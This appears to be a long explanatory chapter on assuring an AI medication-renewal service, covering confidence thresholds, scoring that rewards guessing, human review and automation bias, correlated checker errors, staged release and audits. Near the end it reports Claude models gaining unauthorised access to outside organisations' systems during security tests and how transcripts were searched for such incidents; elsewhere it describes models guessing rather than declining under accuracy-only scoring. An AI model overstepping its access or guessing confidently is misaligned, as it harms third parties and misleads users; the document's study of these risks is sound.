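*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides itself. To see what hand-over achieves, testers sort the cases by the system's confidence, remove the least confident ones step by step, and plot the error rate of the rest against the coverage. For a version of the renewal service that gives 118 wrong doses a year when it decides every request, the curve might run like this:

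| Coverage | Wrong doses per year | Error rate among decided requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 118 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 95% | 60 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 90% | 40 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The team should stop handing over more requests near 95%, even though the error rate would keep falling. The first 10,000 hand-overs prevent 58 wrong doses, or about 11,500 units of harm, at a cost of 10,000. The next 10,000 cost the same but prevent only about 4,000 units. Chow's rule is based on the risk of the next request to hand over, and the average risk among the requests the service keeps can be a poor guide to that.

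*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with an ideal. If a system is right in a share *a* of all cases and its confidence ranks those cases above all the others, it can decide that whole share without an error. At a higher coverage *c*, its accuracy is *a*/*c*. An ideal renewal service would hand over exactly the 118 requests it would otherwise get wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, handing over 5% of requests would prevent only 5% of the wrong doses, about six a year.

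### Calibration and discrimination

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can have either without the other. A renewal service that stated 99.94% confidence on every request would be almost perfectly calibrated, since it gives 118 wrong doses in 200,000, but its confidence would be no help in choosing which requests to hand over. A service that stated 60% whenever it was right and 50% whenever it was wrong would be badly calibrated, but handing over every request below 55% would catch all its errors.

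Developers often try to correct a system's confidence scores by rescaling them. Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little to improve the choice of which cases to hand over, because rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the curve of errors against coverage unchanged. In their tests on a standard set of photographs, the most common rescaling method made the models much better calibrated but barely changed the curve. Averaging five separately trained models improved the curve most, because it changed the order. A buyer should therefore ask for the curve, particularly since the Princeton study of AI agents found that newer models were better calibrated but, on general-assistant tasks, their confidence scores were no better at separating successes from failures.

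The wording of an answer is a poor substitute for a confidence score. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Of the answers that did express doubt, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the rest. Ranking answers by their wording would place a right answer above a wrong one 56% of the time, against 50% by chance.

### Experiments with systems that decline cases

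Handing over uncertain cases can work well on some tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small language models check their own answers. With this check as its confidence score, one model could answer 46.3% of a set of science questions at an error rate of 10%, compared with 0.9% when the score was an average of its word probabilities. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the check helped much less, and a different score based on word probabilities did better.

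In *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that could decline questions had an error rate of 10.4% among its answers, compared with 51.8% for the plain model. The share of questions answered fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Declining explains only part of the improvement, because correct answers rose from about 41% of all questions to 56%. The assistant must therefore have correctly answered some questions that the plain model did not.

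Results on medical images are more sobering. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight openly available models whether slices from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. The researchers tried every possible threshold on 1,206 slices from patients treated for brain tumours. They were looking for the largest share that a model could decide within a given error rate:

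| Error rate allowed | Best model | The other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 24.4% | At most 2.5% |

The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the right answers, which should have made the models' results look better than they were. The confidence of the best model, Gemma-4-12B, depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct. Its confidence averaged 0.97 when it reported an abnormality and about 0.91 when it reported none, whether it was right or wrong.

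This had an odd consequence when the researchers added 2,682 slices from healthy volunteers. For all eight models, the link between confidence and correctness reversed between the two groups. One model, InternVL2.5-8B, met the 5% target on the volunteers without handing over anything, because it seldom reported an abnormality. On the patients it missed more than half of them. A hospital that validated its threshold on healthy people would have favoured the models that miss the most tumours. (The models are fairly small and saw single slices, not whole scans, so stronger systems may do better. The reference answers also counted changes caused by treatment as abnormal.)

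Even when hand-over improves accuracy, it may mainly reduce the less important kind of error. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a system that looked for abnormalities in images of the gut classified 68.3% of all images correctly, and 85.2% of the quarter it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and the system still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter. The renewal team therefore needs a separate curve for each grade of failure.

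### Scoring that rewards guessing

Models may answer when they should decline partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that selecting and training models to do well on such tests produces models that guess.

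The remedy is to penalise errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and declining scores 0, a model with a probability *q* of being right should answer only when

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *L* > 0, which means *q* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 9, the system should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. This is Chow's rule in another form. In the renewal example, a correct decision avoids the 1 unit of harm that a referral would do, while a serious failure does 99 units more harm than a referral. The penalty is 99, so the service has to be 99% sure. For grave failures the penalty is 9,999.

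Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%. The safeguard therefore makes the model look worse on accuracy alone, but raises its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carries a penalty of 1, and the other three models showed the same pattern.

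The researchers then told the models the penalty in advance. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always declined would have scored higher.

These results show that accuracy scores can make a developer reject a useful safeguard. They don't show how much of the guessing comes from scoring. The researchers trace some errors to an earlier stage of training, in which a model can't reliably learn facts that appear only once in its data. A buyer can still act on the argument by scoring candidate systems with its own penalties.

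### Choosing the threshold from test cases

A team can also ignore what a confidence score claims to mean and set the threshold by experiment. *Conformal risk control*, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, does this with a mathematical guarantee. The team takes *n* cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and counts how many failures would get through at each threshold. It then chooses the most permissive threshold at which

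(failures that get through + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate it will accept. A case that the service hands over counts as no failure, so a stricter threshold can never increase the count. The guarantee is that the next case has, on average, a probability of at most α of being one that the service decides wrongly.

With 6,000 requests and a limit of 1 in 2,000 for wrong doses, the team can choose a threshold that lets two wrong doses through. The method works with any confidence score, but with a poor one the team will have to hand over most of the requests.

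The α in this guarantee is a share of all requests, including those handed over. If the service decides only half of them, an α of 1 in 2,000 allows errors in 1 in 1,000 of the requests it decides. That suits the renewal team, whose budget is a number of wrong doses per year. Someone who wants to limit the error rate among the decided cases can't apply the method directly, because that rate can go up when the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail completely for quantities that behave this way.

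The guarantee is also weaker than 95% confidence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it averages over both the next case and all the calibration samples the team might have drawn. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too lenient. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to mark growths in images of the gut, they aimed to miss at most 10% of the affected area. They missed 9.9% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data, but results typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. By comparison, if the team tested a finished service on 6,000 requests and saw two wrong doses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong doses would be about 1 in 950, not 1 in 2,000.

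A team that wants that kind of bound has to fix the threshold first and then test it on new cases. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one model could decide 12% of cases at a 5% error rate when the researchers chose the threshold on the same cases they scored. When they chose it on separate data, the share fell to 2%. For nearly every model, the upper bound on the error rate was above the 5% target.

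### Unfamiliar cases and very small risks

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Requests drawn at random from the same year meet this condition, but it fails when the mix of patients or the medical advice changes. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that change, but a team can't calibrate for a change it hasn't seen.

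Handing cases over matters most when they are unfamiliar, but that is also when a model's confidence is least reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images, using both clean images and images distorted with effects such as cloud and blur. On clean images, dropping the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. As the distortion grew, this improvement shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models, dropping those cases lowered accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar decline when they tested a cancer-detection model on images from a different hospital.

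Rare conditions cause the same problem without any change over time. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that letting a system decline cases can do harm for under-represented conditions, even when its overall calibration looks good.

The renewal team can partly avoid this problem by using ordinary code, rather than the model, to detect unusual cases. The code can hand over every request with a missing blood test, a drug added in the past month or an unusual combination of medicines, whatever the model's confidence. These rules cover only the kinds of unusual case that someone thought of in advance.

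Very small thresholds are also hard to check, and better models alone won't solve this. Under Chow's rule, the service keeps a request only if the chance of a grave failure is at most 1 in 10,000. To confirm by counting that requests just inside this threshold are that safe, the team would need 30,000 of them without a grave failure. If 5% of its 6,000 test requests fall near the threshold, it has only 300. Even if none of those fails gravely, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1 in 100, so the true risk could be a hundred times the threshold without the test showing it. The models in the brain-scan study could not have reported so small a risk, because they gave their confidence in whole percentages and often repeated the same round number for hundreds of images.

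For wrong doses, where the threshold is about 1 in 100, the team can measure whether hand-over works and adjust it. For grave failures, the team should rely mainly on fixed limits and simple rules, with the model's confidence as an extra safeguard.

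## Having people or a second system check the output

The renewal team can also have someone check the service's decisions before they reach a patient. A grave error then does harm only if the service makes it and the check misses it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write the rate of errors that get through as

*p* × (1 − *q*)

where *p* is the system's error rate and *q* is the share of its errors that the check catches. If a pharmacist catches 80% of grave errors, only one in five gets through, so the service can make five times as many and still meet the limit:

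| Grave errors the pharmacist catches | Limit for the service alone | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |

The team can afford to judge about 6,000 cases, so counting alone would be enough only if the pharmacist caught 99% of grave errors.

The catch rate is uncertain too. If the team plants 100 grave errors and pharmacists catch 80, the 95% lower bound on their catch rate is about 72%, which tightens the service's limit from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 56,000. The formula also leaves out mistakes that the check introduces. If pharmacists turned 1 in 100,000 good decisions into grave errors, they would add two hospital stays a year, twice what the limit allows.

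### What reviewers catch

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

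| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't transfer directly to a clinic, because the AI system was imaginary and the researchers chose its error rate. They do show that experienced specialists can miss more than half of the errors in a task they know well.

AI training doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.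 That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Both scores are averages over all six cases, so the gap on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then looked at an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still,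 a team that adds sources to help its reviewers should test whether those sources also make wrong answers more persuasive. Explanations may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of those. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%.

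These are not catch rates of 90% and 93%, because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right, and neither count includes reviewers who were already wrong and stayed wrong. The check fails whether the AI misled the reviewer or the reviewer would have made the same mistake anyway, since the error still reaches the patient.

There is less direct evidence about prescriptions. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors, and another in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Neither study reports how often pharmacists catch an AI service's errors, so the renewal team has to measure that rate itself.

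The pharmacists' own assessments can't establish how well they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

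### Rare errors

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

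Specialists who read mammograms also miss cancers partly because cancers are rare, according to research cited in *The message matters*. Rarity can instead make people too ready to see a target. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which effect occurs can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right.

The renewal service's grave errors would be far rarer than the targets in these experiments. If ten pharmacists share the 200,000 yearly requests and the service makes a grave error in 1 request in 40,000, each pharmacist would see one every two years on average. They would see wrong doses more often, which might keep them alert, but the team has no good reason to assume they would catch 80% of the grave errors.

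### When a better system weakens its check

Suppose the service gives a wrong dose in 1 request in 1,000 and pharmacists catch 80% of these errors, so a wrong dose gets through in 1 request in 5,000. The developers then halve the error rate. If the pharmacists now see so few errors that they catch only 50%, a wrong dose gets through in 1 request in 4,000, and patients are worse off than before.

This happens only if the catch rate falls steeply. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate roughly quadrupled when targets became 50 times rarer, but missed targets still fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%. This suggests that improving the service is usually worthwhile, but that the team will get only part of the benefit the formula predicts, because the formula assumes a fixed catch rate.

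More reliable AI makes human vigilance more expensive to motivate, according to work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If a reviewer gets a bonus for each correct final decision, careful checking changes the result only when the AI was wrong. If that happens once in 1,000 cases and a careful check takes effort worth €1 to the reviewer, the bonus has to exceed €1,000 per case for checking to be worthwhile. Yin and colleagues proved that with any payment based only on accuracy, the amount needed grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Their proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Most pharmacists also care about their patients, so the result probably applies better to piecework than to medicine.

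An AI reviewer can also check less when told that errors are rarer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model did so when checking figures that another model had extracted from company accounts. The researchers had told it that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and an undetected error would waste 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

Reviewers can also lose their skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn mainly from the AI's failures and forget at a steady rate. The model implies that staff in a radiology department with good AI would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from it to stay able to work alone. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but research on older kinds of automation has found a similar problem. *Predicting Return-to-Manual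 Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis that found more automation improved routine work but made people worse at taking over when it failed.

A better system tends to get more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the agency doesn't hire more reviewers, each application also gets a third as much attention as before.

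### Ways to improve human review

Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a gun into a bag's scan to test staff, then tells them it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting targets also makes people better at finding real ones. Students looked for a rare letter among similar ones, and the researchers added trials that always contained it. In an experiment with 32 people, the planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter, and did not increase false alarms.

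In another of their experiments, people searched for two different letters, and the researchers planted only one of them. People got no better at finding the other. The renewal team should therefore plant every kind of grave error on its list, and expect no help with kinds it hasn't thought of. Planting also adds work, since matching the first experiment's proportion of one plant in every six trials would mean adding 40,000 false requests a year. The team might manage with fewer, but it would have to test that. It also needs a reliable way to stop planted errors from reaching patients.

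Yin and colleagues showed that a bonus for finding planted errors can also keep reviewers trying, however rare the real errors are.

Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites studies in which people relied too much on computer marks, especially when the marks appeared at the start rather than after a first reading. But people who decide first can still be misled. The physicians in Chanda's study answered first, and so did the participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, who read X-rays. When the AI was wrong, it still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and that of students by 9.6. A pharmacist who decides every request independently also does all the work the service was meant to save, so this remedy suits a small group of dangerous requests.

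Warnings about specific cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians saw AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. One group also saw the AI's overall accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The traffic light would also mislead people whenever the three models made the same mistake as the AI.

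Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies that have failed in search experiments, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Reviewing fewer cases looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. The version of the renewal service described earlier gave 118 wrong doses a year, 58 of them among the 5% of requests it was least confident about. If pharmacists check every request in a hurry and catch half of the errors, they prevent 59 wrong doses. If they check only the least confident 5% and catch 90% of the errors there, they prevent 52 while reviewing a twentieth of the cases. Errors are also about ten times as common in that group as in requests overall, which should help the pharmacists stay alert. But the other 60 errors go through with no human check.

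Extra time by itself may help less. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a right judgement about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but time pressure made the resulting errors larger.

### A second program as the check

A second program can check every request. If two systems each fail in 1 case in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together in 1 case in a million. Engineers once hoped to get extremely reliable software this way. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the computer uses the answer most versions give.

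Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

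If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The students had not copied from each other, and the shared mistakes occurred across both universities. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

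In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though much of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three failed 419 times because many programs used the same wrong circle in a geometric calculation.

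Knight and Leveson drew a fair conclusion from their own result, which was that a second version may help, but less than multiplication suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much less. If two systems have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

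If a system and its checker have error rates of 10% and 5%, both err on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, but this can be as high as 5% when they are not. Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. Suppose the renewal service and a checking model each make a grave error in 1 request in 2,000. If the errors are independent, both err on the same request once in 4 million. With a correlation of 0.26, this happens once in about 7,700 requests, so the checking model catches roughly 74% of the service's grave errors, rather than the 99.95% it would catch if the errors were independent.

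The 0.26 figure is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within a family. They used signals inside the models that indicate whether a model treats a claim as true. The errors were fairly common ones on true-or-false claims, so the team can't assume the same correlation for rare prescribing errors. It can't easily measure that correlation either, because experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

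Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors were so similar that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 maths problems wrong. Those problems made up 5.2% of the set, about twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, but no method of choosing among the models' answers could have got any of those problems right.

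A more accurate model may not be a more independent checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Voting also wastes some of the disagreement that does exist, because a majority can outvote a model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. For a safety check, it therefore makes more sense to let any system raise an objection and have a person review it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93.

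Litvak did not count false alarms, which limit how many checkers a team can use. If four checking models each wrongly flag 2% of renewals, up to 8% of patients could get a needless referral, above the renewal team's limit of 5%. The team should measure the combined false-alarm rate as well as the combined catch rate.

All seven errors that every reviewer missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Likewise, a second model that reads the same patient record as the renewal service will probably miss the same unrecorded allergy. A check that uses different information would be more useful, even if it is much simpler. Ordinary code could compare the request with the pharmacy's sales records, or the service could ask the patient about allergies and new medicines before each renewal.

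### Delaying, capping and undoing actions

A team can also reduce the harm an error does without making errors rarer. A bank can hold a large payment for a day before sending it. A company can let an AI agent mark database records for deletion but keep them for a month, so that records marked by mistake can be restored in an afternoon. Because each error then does less harm, the team can tolerate a higher error rate.

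Suppose the renewal service waits a day before the pharmacy hands over a medicine and checks for new hospital records in that time. If this halves the share of wrong doses that put someone in hospital, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the average harm per wrong dose falls from 199 units to about 150, even though the service makes wrong decisions just as often. The limit on hospital stays would then allow a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 requests, but the separate limit for serious failures would still restrict the service to 1 in 2,000.

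A delay helps only if someone uses it to look for errors and it is long enough to find them. If patients usually discover a wrong dose at their next check-up, a one-day wait with no check only delays their medicine. Some patients will run out before the wait ends, so the service could give them a three-day supply immediately and the rest after the check.

Capping the harm from each error can increase total harm if it also leads to more errors. If the service renews medicines for 30 days instead of 90, each wrong dose does less harm, but patients have to ask three times as often. With 600,000 requests a year instead of 200,000, and the same error rate of 1 in 2,000, there would be 300 wrong doses a year instead of 100. Even if each were half as likely to put someone in hospital, hospital stays would rise from 1 a year to 1.5.

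*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent to an earlier state may not undo its effects on the outside world. For example, restoring a mailbox doesn't unsend an email. A team that relies on undoing mistakes should therefore practise undoing them, and treat any effect it can't reverse as permanent when it grades the severity of a failure.

Some systems can switch to a safe state whenever a check fails. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals near Gothenburg that ran on two programs and turned red if the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310's wing flap control system also ran on two programs. It disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could land safely without it. Trains can usually stop safely, but patients may be harmed if the renewal service stops and they go without medicine. If the service stops whenever its checks disagree, it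 needs enough pharmacists on call to take over the requests.

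## Releasing in stages and watching for errors

Even with excluded drugs, hand-over and a second check, the renewal team can't show before release that the service meets its limit of one grave failure in 200,000 requests. Real use would provide that evidence but expose patients to the service's errors. The team can limit how many patients are exposed by starting with a small share of requests and expanding only while the record stays good.

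### How large to make each stage

The Federal Highway Administration's *Software Reliability* (2004), a handbook for engineers, gives a method for sizing the stages. Suppose a system has handled *n* randomly chosen cases without a failure and will now handle *N* more. If its error rate is *p*, the chance that all of these are clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Nobody knows *p*, so the handbook averages over every possible value. It treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test, then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rates that make *n* clean cases likely. After the test, the weight on each rate is

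(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*

Multiplying this by (1 − *p*)^*N* and adding up over all values of *p* gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1) that the next *N* cases are clean. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

*N* / (*n* + *N* + 1)

If *N* equals *n*, this is just under one half. If *N* is a thousand times *n*, it is about 99.9%. The handbook therefore recommends releasing a system in phases, each a multiple of the one before, and using the results of each phase as the test for the next.

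Suppose the renewal team counts only grave failures, has 6,000 clean test cases, and makes each stage as large as the whole record so far:

| Stage | Requests decided | Total clean cases afterwards | 95% upper bound on the grave failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
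| 4 | 48,000 | 96,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 96,000 | 192,000 | 1 in 64,000 |

Patients make about 50,000 requests every three months. If each of the first four stages lasts three months, the service decides 12%, 24%, 48% and then 96% of requests. The fifth stage takes almost six months at full traffic.

After a year and a half without a grave failure, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about three hospital stays a year, which is above the limit of one. The service would have to run at full traffic for another two years to reach 600,000 cases without a grave failure.

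Releasing in stages limits the damage if the service is bad. Suppose its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, which the test couldn't rule out. A full release would put about 100 patients in hospital in a year. In the first stage, the service decides about 2,000 requests a month, so the team should expect one hospital stay a month until it notices the problem.

### Is the formula too pessimistic?

Under the handbook's assumption, each stage has about a 50% chance of passing without a grave failure, so the chance of passing all five is 6,001/192,001, or about 3%. Dividing the same requests into more stages gives the team more opportunities to review the results but doesn't change this figure.

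The 3% comes from an assumption that nobody building such a service would make. If all error rates are equally likely, there is an even chance beforehand that the service fails gravely on more than half of its requests. After 6,000 clean cases, the same assumption leaves only a 3% chance that the service meets its limit. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption about grave failures | Chance of passing all five stages clean |
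|---|---|
| All rates equally likely before the test | 3% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that favours very low and very high rates | 18% |
| True rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 200,000 | 39% |
| True rate a tenth of the limit | 91% |
| 90% belief that the service can't cause a grave failure, with the worst case otherwise | 91% |

So the formula is a poor forecast for a service that the team has good reason to trust. It is still useful for choosing stage sizes because it doesn't depend on the supplier's claims about its product. If the assumption is too pessimistic, the main drawback is a slower release.

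The formula can also be too optimistic, because it depends on the same conditions as the rule of three. If many new patients arrive in stage 3, part of the earlier record no longer applies, and doubling may be too fast.

### Stopping rules

A service exactly at its limit has a 61% chance of at least one grave failure during the five stages. A team that abandons the release at the first such failure will therefore often reject a service that meets its limit. But a team with no rule will be tempted to explain every failure away, especially after spending a year on the release. Before the first stage, the team should write down what would make it expand, hold or stop the release.

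The renewal team might have pharmacists audit 6,000 random decisions in each stage and adopt these rules:

| Grade | Expand if | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | At most 270 needless referrals in the audit | 330 or more in the audit |
| Serious | The whole audited record puts the upper bound below 1 in 2,000 | 7 or more wrong doses in one audit |
| Grave | None in this stage | The first comes within 10,000 live requests, the second within 71,000 or the third within 164,000 |

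If the results fall between the two columns, the team holds the service at its current size and collects more evidence.

A service exactly at the limit for wrong doses would average three per audit and would produce seven or more in only about 3% of audits. Over five audits, it would have about a 16% chance of being stopped by mistake, compared with about 1 in 200 for a service at half the limit.

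One hospital stay is much stronger evidence in stage 1 than in stage 5, because a service at the limit has a 3% chance of causing one in its first 6,000 live requests but a 38% chance in the last 96,000. Each of the three thresholds for grave failures would stop such a service 5% of the time, so together they would stop it at most 15% of the time. If the true rate were ten times the limit, the team would stop the release before the 71,000th live request at least 87% of the time.

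The handbook's method also works after a failure. With one failure in *n* cases, the chance of no failures in the next *N* is roughly (*n* / (*n* + *N*))². To keep the chance of another failure below one half, the next stage should be at most about 41% of the number of cases so far. For example, after one grave failure in 48,000 requests, the team would plan a stage of about 20,000. If the developers retrain the service, the team should restart the count and make the next stage small again.

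A stopping rule also needs someone with the authority to use it and enough pharmacists to take over the requests again. If the company lays off its pharmacists in stage 4, stopping in stage 5 could leave thousands of patients without medicine.

### Auditing live decisions

Pharmacists can judge all 6,000 first-stage decisions in about 500 hours. By the fifth stage, the same effort covers 1 decision in 16. A program should choose this sample at random from all decisions, including those that looked routine and drew no complaint. The team can add a second sample from the riskiest groups and reweight the results.

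Sampling won't work for grave failures. If two patients in 96,000 end up in hospital, a sample of 1 in 16 will probably include neither. The team should instead have a program match every renewal against hospital admissions, then have a clinician examine the matches.

An audit can also miss errors if it covers only the places where people expect them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Claude turned out to have had internet access in another set of transcripts too, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January.

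Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would also find all four 5% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

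### Errors that nobody reports

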